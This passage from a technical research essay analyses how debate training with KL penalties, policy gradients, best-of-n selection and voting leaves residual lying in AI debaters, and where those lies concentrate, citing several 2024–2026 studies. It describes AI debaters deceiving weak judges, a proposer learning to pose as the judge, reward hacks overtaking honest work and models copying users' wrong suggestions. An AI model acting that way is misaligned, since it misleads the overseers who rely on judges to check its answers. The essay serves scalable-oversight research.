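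The step size in these formulas acts directly on probabilities, while a published learning rate, such as 10⁻⁶, acts on a network's weights, so a developer would have to measure the effective temperature using questions with known answers. If the reference policy lies 20% of the time, the trained debater lies 2% of the time and the margin is 0.3, training has divided the odds of lying by about 12. Dividing 0.3 by the natural logarithm of 12 gives an effective temperature of 0.12. For ordinary training, this measurement may not carry over to other margins or longer runs.

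### Why ordinary policy gradients leave more lies

Language models normally learn by policy gradients rather than multiplicative updates. Policy gradients adjust the model's scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. The research group Geodesic analyzed them in a toy model that applies the softmax function to one score per answer. In this model, an update changes an answer's score in proportion to the product of its probability and its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average.

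Because each update depends on the answer's probability, the lie rate falls more slowly as it gets smaller. With one true and one false answer, a small lie rate q falls by about 2η · m · q² at each step, so after a large number of steps T it is roughly 1/(2η · m · T). The table again uses a margin m of 0.3 and a reference policy that lies 20% of the time.

| Step size × number of steps | Effective temperature if updates were multiplicative | Residue, multiplicative updates | Residue, policy gradients |
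|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 2 in 100 trillion | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | effectively zero | 0.17% |

Ten times as much training removes only about nine tenths of the remaining lies. The choice of optimizer and rescaling the rewards can change this rate in real runs, but the training signal still weakens as lies become rare.

This calculation uses the average update, while real training depends on a limited number of samples. A lie with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16 responses. If a group contains only true answers and they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) had to account for this in a game where an agent tries to leave a room. Every attempt would have succeeded within the original limit of 20 steps, so the training runs used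 limits of four to seven.

Small margins also take many samples to detect. If the chance of winning differs by 0.01 between a true and a false answer, each answer needs about 20,000 win-or-lose verdicts before the difference reaches two standard errors. A low effective temperature requires detecting differences this small during training, and noise in the judge's verdicts can hide them.

### When training on one question changes another

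A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so an update on one question can make lies on another rarer or more common, even if the model never produces those lies during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how training spreads traits that the reward does not mention. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that depends only on the question and the response, the change in its average level during one update is

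ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures the trait in a response and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. Traits that tend to occur in rewarded responses become more common, even if they did nothing to earn the reward. If the trait is falsehood, a small multiplicative step changes the lie rate by −η · m · q(1 − q), which agrees with the effective temperature formula.

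One experiment trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with no KL penalty. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were correct varied across runs, from 10% to 90%. A comparison model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

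When the suggestions were right at least half the time, some models learned to copy them. One of three runs at 50%, two of three at 75% and two of three at 90% followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time hardly followed them at all.

Some models made a habit of copying the suggested answer before they had learned the arithmetic, because copying earned enough reward on questions where the suggestion was right. They kept copying when the suggestion was wrong, even though the answer key gave the truth a margin of 1 on those questions, and a separate calculation for each question would predict almost no false answers there. These runs had only 100 updates, and longer training might have corrected the habit. Still, they show that a perfect judge and no penalty do not guarantee a small residue. A debater could similarly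 learn a habit on questions where it usually leads to the truth and carry it over to questions where it leads to a lie.

Soubki and colleagues' estimates matched the measured changes closely, including in another experiment that tracked features inside a model and used a KL coefficient of 0.02. But the Price equation uses probabilities from the updated model, so it can describe an update only after it has happened. A developer cannot use it alone to predict how much lying will remain.

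### How starting probabilities shape the result

With a KL penalty, two answers that earn the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. Policy gradients can instead widen the gap between their probabilities. In Geodesic's toy model, two answers earn the same high reward and a third earns less. While the third loses probability, the more likely of the two good answers gets larger updates, and it eventually ends up with almost all the probability.

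Suppose a judge always rejects an absurd answer but cannot distinguish a persuasive lie from the truth. The debater starts with 70% of its probability on the absurd answer, 20% on the lie and 10% on the truth. In this model, the odds of the lie against the truth rise from 2:1 to about 14:1 by the time the absurd answer falls to 1%. An exact KL penalty would have left the odds at 2:1. If the truth had started with 20% and the lie with 10%, the same process would have favored the truth.

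Geodesic also considered a choice between doing a task properly, which works 80% of the time, and a hack that always gets the full reward. If the hack's starting probability is low enough, the model first learns to do the task properly, but more training eventually shifts it to the hack. A persuasive lie could take over in the same way. If the judge favors such a lie, stopping early would protect honesty, though it would leave more of the ordinary lies. When Geodesic simulated training with small samples, a few early successes sometimes led the model to the hack from starting points where it would not otherwise have reached it in the same amount of training. Geodesic stresses that these toy models are not proof that large language models behave this way.

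### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use the judge without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, the reference policy produces n answers to a question and the judge keeps the one it ranks highest, a method that Gould and colleagues applied to debate. Suppose the samples are independent and the judge always ranks true answers above false ones. The result is then false only if every sample is false, so

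**probability of a false answer = μ(false)ⁿ.**

If the reference policy lies 20% of the time, two samples reduce this to 4% and four to 0.16%. The number of samples, n, plays a role similar to 1/τ, since 0.2ⁿ equals exp(−n · log 5). The probability of a false answer stays above zero for any finite n.

The formula fails if the judge makes mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters. The next table compares a perfect ranker with two judges that misjudge only 1% of the reference policy's lies. One judge ranks those lies equal to true answers and picks among tied answers at random, while the other ranks them above every true answer.

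| Samples | Perfect ranker | 1% of lies tie with the truth | 1% of lies beat the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.40% | 0.95% |
| 16 | effectively zero | 0.25% | 3.2% |
| 64 | effectively zero | 0.25% | 12% |
| 256 | effectively zero | 0.25% | 40% |

With ties, the rate stops falling at 0.25%, the proportion of persuasive lies among the answers that tie for first place. If the persuasive lies beat the truth, each extra sample gives the reference policy another chance to produce one. The probability of a false answer is then

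1 − (1 − f)ⁿ + gⁿ,

where f is the reference probability of a persuasive lie and g that of an ordinary one. In this example, it is lowest at four samples and approaches 100% as n grows.

Random mistakes by the judge do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose the judge compares answers in a knockout contest and, whenever a true answer meets a false one, independently picks the true one 80% of the time. With 16 samples, the lie rate falls to about 0.9%, and each further doubling of the samples cuts it by about 60%.

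## Whether lying concentrates on questions that are hard to judge

The same trained debater can lie at very different rates on different questions because the judge's margin varies between them. With a temperature of 0.05 and a reference policy that lies 20% of the time, the trained debater lies about 0.06% of the time when the margin is 0.3, 14% when it is 0.02, and 40% when it is −0.05, where the judge slightly favors the lie. A developer who tested this debater only on questions with large margins would find almost no lying.

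A question can be hard to judge without being hard to answer. A debater may know the date of an obscure event while the judge has no way to confirm it. Conversely, an equation may take hours to solve, but a judge can check the solution by substituting it back. The two kinds of difficulty often occur together, which makes the prediction hard to test.

### The average over questions

Suppose first that the judge favors the truth on every question, but that some margins are close to zero. Let f(m) be the density of margins, so that the share of questions in a narrow band of margins is f(m) times the width of the band. If the reference odds ρ are the same for every question, the average residue is

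∫ f(m) · ρ · exp(−m/τ) / [1 + ρ · exp(−m/τ)] dm.

At a low temperature, only margins of up to a few times τ contribute much to this integral. The density hardly changes over such a short range, so f(0) can replace f(m). The remaining integral has an exact solution, which gives

**average residue ≈ τ · f(0) · log(1 + ρ).**

As the temperature τ falls, the residual probability of lying on any single question falls exponentially, but the average across questions falls only in proportion to τ, because some questions always have margins smaller than τ. The next table assumes that margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and that the reference policy lies 20% of the time. The density f(0) is then 2, so 2% of questions have margins between 0 and 0.01.

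| Temperature | Average residue | Residue if every question had the average margin, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.45% | about 3 in a trillion |
| 0.001 | 0.045% | effectively zero |

About 94% of the remaining lies fall on questions with margins below 3τ, where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.01, these are the 6% of questions with margins below 0.03. At τ = 0.1, they are the 60% of questions with margins below 0.3, so lying is much less concentrated.

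The approximation holds only if some questions have margins near zero. If every margin were above 0.1, the average residue would fall exponentially too. If the judge could do no better than guess on 5% of the questions, the lie rate on those questions would stay at the reference policy's 20% at every temperature, adding one percentage point to the average.

The concentration of lies on hard-to-judge questions also depends on using the exact KL penalty. With the K3 estimator in the loss, the probability of lying falls much more slowly as the margin grows. At a temperature of 0.01, the average probability left on false answers in this example is then 1.6%, and only 36% of the lies fall on questions with margins below 0.03. The rest fall on questions the judge handles fairly well.

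### Questions on which the judge favors the lie

The judge may also favor the lie on some questions. On those, lowering the temperature makes the truth rare. The same integral shows that truthful answers on misjudged questions reduce the total lie rate by about τ · f(0) · log(1 + 1/ρ). The total is therefore

P(m < 0) − τ · f(0) · log(1 + 1/ρ) + τ · f(0) · log(1 + ρ),

where P(m < 0) is the share of questions that the judge gets backward. The two logarithms combine to give

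**total lie rate ≈ P(m < 0) + τ · f(0) · log ρ.**

If the reference policy is usually right, ρ is below one and log ρ is negative, so a small penalty reduces total lying. The penalty keeps some lies on questions with small positive margins, but it keeps more truthful answers on questions with small negative margins. With reference odds of 0.25, the term for the truthful answers kept, log(1 + 1/ρ), is 1.61, and the term for the lies kept, log(1 + ρ), is 0.22.

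Suppose margins are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.4, so the judge favors the lie on a fifth of the questions. In the two-debater game, the judge's accuracy in contested debates would range from 40% to 90%. The reference policy again lies 20% of the time.

| Temperature | Lie rate on the misjudged fifth | Lie rate on other questions | Total lie rate | Share of lies on the misjudged fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
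| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 0.6% | 17% | 97% |
| 0.07 | 34% | 3.9% | 10% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 9.5% | 12% | 39% |
| extremely large | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Total lying is lowest at a temperature of about 0.07, where it is half what it is with no penalty or an overwhelming one. Lies become more concentrated on the misjudged questions as the temperature falls, even below 0.07, where the total rises again.

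A lie overtakes the truth when the margin falls below τ · log ρ, and averaging this rule over questions shows which temperatures are best. An intermediate temperature is best if the reference policy is usually right, the average margin is positive and the density of margins is above zero at m = 0. If the judge never favors a lie, a lower temperature is always better. If the reference policy is usually wrong, log ρ is positive, so a lower temperature is also better, at least when the temperature is near zero.

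A developer cannot calculate the best temperature without knowing how margins are distributed, including how many are negative. Finding that out requires questions with known answers.

### If the reference model errs more on the same questions

So far we have assumed that the reference policy lies at the same rate on every question. It probably errs more on questions the judge also finds hard, since both struggle with obscure facts and long calculations. If ρ varies with the margin, both approximations still hold at low temperatures, but ρ then stands for the reference odds on questions with margins near zero.

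Reference policies with the same overall error rate can differ in these odds. For example, a policy that lies 44% of the time on questions with margins below 0.1 and 4% of the time on the rest still averages 20% if margins are again spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.4. But at a temperature of 0.07 the trained debater lies 18% of the time instead of 10%, and no other temperature does noticeably better. The penalty protects truthful answers on misjudged questions only if the reference policy often answers those questions truthfully.

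If the reference policy lied 60% of the time on questions with margins near zero, log ρ would be positive there, and even a small penalty would increase total lying. A developer who knew only that the reference policy was right 80% of the time could not tell which of these cases applied.

### Errors that come from inability

A debater that cannot solve a problem will usually give a false answer to it, with or without a KL penalty. Inability can therefore produce the same pattern as residual lying. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right on three quarters of the problems and 20% right on the remaining quarter, which the judge also finds hard. Then 84% of the model's errors fall on questions that are hard to judge, even without a KL penalty.

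In the formula, inability appears as a very large ρ. If a model finds the right answer once in 100,000 attempts, its reference odds are about 100,000. With a temperature of 0.05 and a reward based on the answer key, the margin is 1, and the formula predicts that the trained model will almost always be right at equilibrium. In practice, training would not reach that equilibrium, and the model would stay wrong. If training samples 16 answers at a time, only about one group in 6,000 would contain a correct answer to reinforce.

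Two tests can help distinguish residual lying from inability. Replacing the judge with an answer key should remove nearly all of the residual lying at the temperatures considered here, but it cannot enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond its ability. Inability is also a poor explanation for a trained debater's wrong answer if the reference model already answers the question correctly in a reasonable share of attempts.

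### Debate training on mathematics problems

Kenton and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their experiments. The table gives the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on held-out problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy | False answers | False answers beyond the answer-key run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | 27.4% | 4.7 points |
| Debate | 74.7% | 25.3% | 2.6 points |
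| Answer key | 77.3% | 22.7% | – |

Even a perfect reward left the model wrong on more than a fifth of the problems, so counting the debate-trained model's entire 25.3% error rate as residue would greatly overstate it. The 2.6-point difference between the two is a better starting point, but it may have other causes. For debate, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. The answer-key result comes from one run. They also used a proprietary training algorithm, so outsiders cannot calculate its temperature.

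The run without a critic gives some support to the idea that accuracy is highest at an intermediate temperature. The proposer's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, while its reward kept rising. Training for longer lowers the effective temperature, so accuracy should rise and then fall if the model usually starts out right and the judge favors some lies. The proposer's habit of posing as the judge is consistent with this explanation, because a rare but persuasive trick has little effect early in training and becomes dominant later. The decline could also have come from general damage to the model's mathematical skills, which the formula doesn't include.

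With a critic, accuracy leveled off after about 40% of training and then stayed close to its peak. This should happen if the critic turns many negative margins into positive ones. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more useful in practice than the higher peak, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. They do not know exactly why accuracy stays stable.

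#### Weakening the judge

In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues changed how well the judge could evaluate answers without changing the proposer's abilities. They turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. They then trained proposers with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

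The accuracy of both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's answers fell least with the rebuttal and most without a critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the standard judge, where rebuttals had made no difference. The proposer's inability to solve some problems cannot explain these differences, because the same model learned from the same problems each time. A worse judge therefore leads to more false answers, and additional arguments can prevent some of them.

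Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly the judge's verdicts get worse may matter more for accuracy than how good they are initially, although worse initial verdicts did slow learning. The formula for unpenalized training predicts this slowdown, since half the margin requires twice the training. At a regularized equilibrium, however, only the final margin matters.

This comparison still averages over all the problems, so it does not show whether the additional errors occurred on the problems where weakening the judge had reduced the margin most.

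#### Telling the proposer to be wrong

In some runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. This instruction changed the reference odds but not the proposer's mathematical ability. With a weakened judge and no critic, the proposer took about 20% of training to learn to ignore it.

Accuracy still reached about its usual peak, so margins were probably large compared with the temperature on most problems that the model could solve. Suppose the instruction raised the share of false answers on those problems from 10% to 90%. Reducing that share to 1% would then take a margin of 6.8 times the temperature. With much smaller margins, the instruction would have noticeably lowered peak accuracy.

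The debater could still have lied often on a few problems with margins near zero. If these were 2% of all problems and it lied on 90% of them instead of 10%, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss when comparing the peaks of noisy curves. A developer would need the lie rate for each problem to find these cases.

### Results for individual questions

Gould and colleagues, of the research organization Arcadia Alignment, looked at 28 individual questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of every solution. After reading each critique, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then calculate which solutions would win under different amounts of selection.

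The model had answered each of the chosen questions correctly in between 5% and 60% of eight attempts. Since it could sometimes solve each one, complete inability cannot account for its errors. The reference odds ρ of a false answer ranged from about 0.7 to 19, so log ρ was positive for most of the questions, and a stronger penalty would mostly have preserved probability on false answers.

Selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised or lowered accuracy depending on the type of question and whether there was a critic. On the programming questions, without a critic, accuracy fell as the win rate rose. Stronger selection favored persuasive errors, as in the best-of-n example where a few lies beat the truth. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

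The benefit of a stronger critic also varied among the ten programming questions. Choosing the most effective of ten critiques added little on average, but it helped on five of the questions. On those five, critics sometimes found a specific input for which the program gave the wrong output, and this convinced the judge.

In one case, the program used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree-shaped network. One critique included calculations for several small networks, all of which matched the formula, and dismissed the matches as accidental. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique used a network with a central point connected to two others and calculated an average of 4 steps, where the formula gives 6. With that critique, the judge gave the program a 0% chance of being correct.

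The correct value is 5. The first step reaches one outer point. From there, each two-step trip through the center has an even chance of ending at the other outer point, so reaching it takes two trips on average, or four more steps. The formula does fail on this network, but the arithmetic in the critique that persuaded the judge was wrong. If a mistaken counterexample can persuade the judge, one might also persuade the judge to reject a correct program. The margin could then be much smaller than this successful refutation suggests.

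On another question, abc374_e, no critic found a working counterexample. The program looked for the cheapest combination of machines with a search method that can skip the best answer. In one of the strongest critiques, the critic identified this weakness but tried only two inputs, and by the critic's own calculations the program handled both correctly. Choosing stronger critiques lowered accuracy on this question. Gould and colleagues conclude that even the best of ten critics could not find a counterexample.

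As in an obfuscated argument, the critic has good reason to suspect an error but cannot demonstrate it. Here, though, a counterexample exists, and a more capable critic could find it. The question is hard to judge with this critic and judge, but might not be with better ones.

These cases show that the margin varies between questions and depends on what the critic can demonstrate. They do not test the exponential relation between margin and lying, because Gould and colleagues ranked solutions and did not use a KL penalty. Ten programming questions are also too few to estimate how margins are distributed near zero.

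### Why overall judge accuracy is not enough

Many more experiments have measured whether debate helps a judge than have trained debaters. Their results appear to offer a way to estimate margins through a common statistic, Youden's J, which is the share of true answers that a judge accepts minus the share of false answers that it accepts. With a proposer and a critic, the margin is defined the same way.

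*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) reports balanced accuracy for eight combinations of task and models. The figures imply that adding a critic raised J by between 0.12 and 0.29 in five of the combinations, compared with letting the proposer defend its answer unopposed, and made no clear difference in the other three. At a temperature of 0.1, raising the margin on a question by 0.28 would reduce the odds of lying by a factor of about 16.

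But they calculated J over all questions together, and a judge can have a high J overall with a margin of zero on every question. For example, a judge could accept every answer to an easy problem and reject every answer to a hard one. With the model that is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the problems and 20% of the time on the rest, this judge would accept 93% of all true answers and 16% of all false ones, so J would be 0.78. But true and false answers to the same problem would get the same verdict, so the proposer would gain nothing by being right, and training with this judge would not change the lie rate.

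The Matthews correlation coefficient and ordinary accuracy have the same weakness when researchers calculate them over many problems. A high value may mean that the judge recognizes good answers, or only that it recognizes easy questions. Only the first ability affects training. To separate the two abilities, researchers need several true and several false answers to the same question.

#### Where critics fail

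These experiments help explain which questions have small margins. In their first set of tests, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped mainly by getting judges to reject wrong answers. In the three combinations where debate worked, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about the same share of right ones. In the two where it did not, judges did less of their own checking when a critic was present. For example, in the correct verdicts reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B checked the answer 82% of the time when it heard only the proposer, and 31% of the time when it also heard a critic. In the rest, it tended to summarize what the debaters had said.

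A judge that relies on the critic repeats the critic's mistakes. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares the judge's recall (a measure of how many answers it classifies correctly) when the critic is right and when the critic is wrong.

| Debater and judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 88% | 47% |
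| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

The researchers add that critics are probably wrong more often on harder questions. A judge would do worse on these questions even without a misleading critic, so the table mixes the effect of misleading critics with the effect of difficulty. Both would make the judge's errors cluster on certain questions. Each critic and judge also came from the same family of models and may share blind spots, which would have the same result. A commenter suggested testing models from different families, which could help separate these causes.

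Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate without training on several kinds of task. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over a single advocate was smaller when the judge could see all the relevant information. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, also consider how far debate can help.

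#### Questions people get wrong

The formula for total lying depends on how often the judge favors the lie, and experiments with people suggest that judges do favor it on some topics. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

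Before the debate, people chose the true statement 41.3% of the time, so a judge who ignored the arguments would have favored the lie. After the debate, they chose the true statement 57.6% of the time. In the two-debater game, this raises the average margin from about −0.09 to 0.08. At a temperature of 0.1 and with a reference policy that lies 20% of the time, a debater would lie 37% of the time if every question had the lower margin and 10% of the time if every question had the higher one.

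In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single advocate. Debate helped on average on these topics too, but about three in ten verdicts after a debate were still wrong.

Results with AI judges were less consistent. When Carro and colleagues did not assign the judge a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. It appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. False answers may have been more persuasive, but the pattern reversed when the judges were of different kinds.

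None of these averages gives the share of questions with negative margins. If people are right 57.6% of the time, they might be slightly better than chance on every question, in which case debaters trained with no penalty would end up entirely honest. But people might also be nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others, and then debaters trained with no penalty would always lie on the questions people get wrong. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people across all their experiments and 100 pairs of statements, which is too few to estimate a margin for each pair.

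### An experiment that would measure it

Good evidence shows that margins differ between questions and that a worse judge leads to more false answers. Some evidence also suggests that optimizing too hard against a judge can increase falsehood, as we would expect if an intermediate temperature works best. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the lies left by a KL penalty occur mostly near a margin of zero, or whether the average amount of lying falls in proportion to the temperature, so both predictions still rest on the mathematics.

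A direct test would need questions with known answers and three measurements for each: the reference odds, the margin and the lie rate after training. For any question, the formula gives

log(odds of lying after training) − log ρ = −m/τ.

If an experimenter plots one point per question, with the left side against the margin, the points should lie on a straight line through the origin with a slope of −1/τ. Subtracting log ρ corrects for differences in how often the reference model errs. The next table gives the predicted lie rates for a reference policy that lies 20% of the time.

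| Margin | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.3% | 0.34% | effectively zero |
| 0.1 | 13% | 5.7% | 0.17% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| −0.05 | 24% | 34% | 75% |

Inability would not produce this pattern, because a model that cannot solve a problem should fail at about the same rate at every temperature. The bottom row is the most informative because the debater there would give up correct answers it had often given before training, and would do so more often with a weaker penalty. As a control, the experimenter could train on the answer key at the same temperatures. The judge would not be the cause of any errors that remained in those runs.

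The questions should all be ones that the reference model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, as in the work of Gould and colleagues. Each level of margin should include both easy and hard problems, so that difficulty is not confounded with margin. Using both a strong and a weak judge would help, because this changes the margins without changing the questions or the debater.

Measuring small margins takes many samples. Suppose the judge's scores for answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 20% of the answers are false. With 50 answers, the standard error of the margin is about 0.11, so the experimenter could not distinguish a margin of 0.1 from zero. With 1,000 answers, it is about 0.024. One critique per answer would be enough, so the debater would produce 2,000 responses, fewer than the 2,550 needed for 50 answers with 50 critiques each. The costs that Gould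 and colleagues report come to about one cent per response, which suggests a cost of roughly $20 per question, not counting the judge or the training.

An experimenter who draws larger samples is also more likely to find rare, unusually persuasive lies. On questions with such lies, there would be more lying after training than the average margin predicts, and the effective margin should predict the amount better.

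A trainable critic complicates the test because its skill, and therefore the margin, changes during training. The experimenter would have to measure the margins again at the end, using the trained critic. A first version could keep the critic fixed, even if that does little to improve accuracy, because the goal is only to test the formula. The KL penalty should also be applied in the reward with the K1 estimator, since using K3 in the loss would change the predicted relationship from a straight line to a curve.

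The hardest complication is that a neural network shares its weights between questions. If the debater learns a general habit of answering truthfully, it may lie less than predicted on misjudged questions. If it learns a trick that works on the judge, it may lie more than predicted on questions with large margins. In either case, lie rates would depend less on each question's margin than the formula predicts, so the line would be flatter. A debater's record on questions that people can check would then be a better guide to its honesty on the others. Random error in the measured margins also flattens the line, so the experimenter would have to estimate that error from repeated measurements before attributing the flatter line to shared weights.

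## Reducing the residue, and how much a safety argument can bear

A developer can reduce the lying that remains under a KL penalty by choosing among the trained debater's answers, changing the penalty, or letting the debater decline to answer. Most of these methods help on questions where the judge favors the truth, but they can make lies more common where the judge favors the lie, even as the average lie rate falls.

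### Choosing the most common answer

The simplest method is to ask the debater the same question several times and keep the most common answer. If the debater lies with probability q and the samples are independent, a majority of five samples is false with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

The general version of this formula is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) explains, when the number of votes grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches one if each voter is right more than half the time, and zero if each voter is usually wrong. The table uses a temperature of 0.05 and a reference policy that lies 20% of the time.

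| Margin | Lie rate, one sample | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06% | effectively zero | effectively zero | True |
| 0.02 | 14% | 2.4% | 0.001% | True |
| −0.05 | 40% | 33% | 17% | True |
| −0.1 | 65% | 76% | 94% | False |

With enough samples, voting always returns the debater's most likely answer, which is false when the margin is below τ · log ρ, or about −0.07 here. If margins are spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.4, voting lowers the total lie rate from 10% to 6%. But this reduction assumes that the reference policy is usually right on every question. If the reference policy lies 44% of the time on questions with margins below 0.1 and 4% of the time on the rest, the debater's total lie rate is about 18% with or without voting.

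Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. The debater that gave a wrong birthday 42% of the time spread its errors over 364 dates. Voting over five samples, with ties broken at random, lowers its error rate to about 9%, compared with 35% if all its errors were the same date.

In practice, models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) proves that the accuracy of a very large vote depends only on a question's "deceptiveness", the share of votes cast that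 go to the wrong answer.

### Cutting off unlikely answers

Developers often prevent a model from choosing its least likely tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that lowering the sampling temperature does not do this, because every token keeps some probability. If 3% of the probability at each step lies on implausible tokens, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one. Top-k sampling therefore keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold such as 95%.

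If a developer applies the 95% threshold to whole answers, a lie with a probability of 1.2% disappears, because the truth alone exceeds the threshold, but a lie with a probability of 14% stays. If the lie has a probability of 97%, the threshold removes the truth instead. When margins range evenly from 0 to 0.5, the temperature is 0.1 and the reference policy lies 20% of the time, the threshold removes every lie on 69% of the questions. The average lie rate falls only from 4.4% to 3.4%, however, because most lies occur on the other 31%.

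Real samplers cut individual unlikely tokens, so they can remove a slip that depends on one unlikely digit but not a misconception stated in ordinary words. They also remove correct but unusual word choices. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this loss with an exclusion rate, the share of word choices in human text that a truncated sampler could never make. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) sets the cutoff by a token's estimated chance of being correct. But it estimates that chance from the token's probability, so a lie made of high-probability tokens still passes.

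### Penalties that allow a probability of zero

The KL penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero because the penalty's slope becomes infinite at zero. For the related problem of choosing tokens, *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, a token gets zero probability if moving even a tiny amount of probability to it would lower the total payoff. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) notes that this can happen only if the penalty's slope at zero is finite. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that replacing the usual entropy bonus with one based on squared probabilities gives clearly inferior actions a probability of exactly zero.

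A simple penalty with a finite slope is the squared distance from the reference policy,

(τ/2) · Σ [π(y) − μ(y)]².

With one true and one false answer, this equals τ · [q − μ(false)]². The debater loses m in its chance of winning for each unit of probability on the lie, so its best choice is

q = μ(false) − m/(2τ),

or zero if this is negative. Lying therefore stops once the margin reaches 2τ · μ(false). At a temperature of 0.1 and with a reference policy that lies 20% of the time, a margin of 0.04 is enough.

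However, this penalty depends on the absolute change in probability, so raising a lie from one in 100,000 to 10% costs about as much as raising it from 20% to 30%. The χ² divergence avoids this by dividing each squared difference by the answer's reference probability. With the same coefficient, τ/2, the best choice is

q = μ(false) · [1 − μ(true) · m/τ],

and lying stops at a margin of τ/μ(true). The table compares the three penalties at τ = 0.1.

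| Reference lie rate | Margin | KL | Squared distance | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3 | 1.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 13% | 0 | 12% |
| 20% | −0.05 | 29% | 45% | 28% |
| 20% | −0.3 | 83% | 100% | 68% |
| 0.001% | −0.3 | 0.02% | 100% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 31% | 0 | 63% |

Squared distance eliminates ordinary lies easily but gives almost no protection against a rare lie that fools the judge. χ² protects well against rare lies but makes it hard for the debater to learn a true answer that the reference policy rarely gives. Squared distance is also awkward for language models because it depends on how many ways an answer can be worded. If an answer has a thousand equally likely wordings instead of one, the same change in its total probability adds a thousand times less to the penalty.

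Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, compared penalties in self-play on general instructions. After three rounds, Mistral-7B won 28.5% of comparisons on a standard benchmark without a penalty, 30.0% with χ², 34.2% with the ordinary KL penalty and 35.4% with a mixture of the ordinary and swapped KL divergences. They did not measure how many false answers remained. The swapped divergence is infinite for a completely honest model, so a developer who chose by win rate would pick the mixture, the penalty under which lies are hardest to remove.

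### Moving the reference policy

A developer can also keep the KL penalty but replace the reference policy with the latest trained policy from time to time. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of lying by exp(−m/τ), so after K rounds they are

ρ · exp(−K · m/τ).

This is the same result as a single round at temperature τ/K, so extra rounds have the same benefits and dangers as a lower temperature. For example, with a margin of −0.05, ten rounds at temperature 0.1 raise the lie rate from 20% to 97%.

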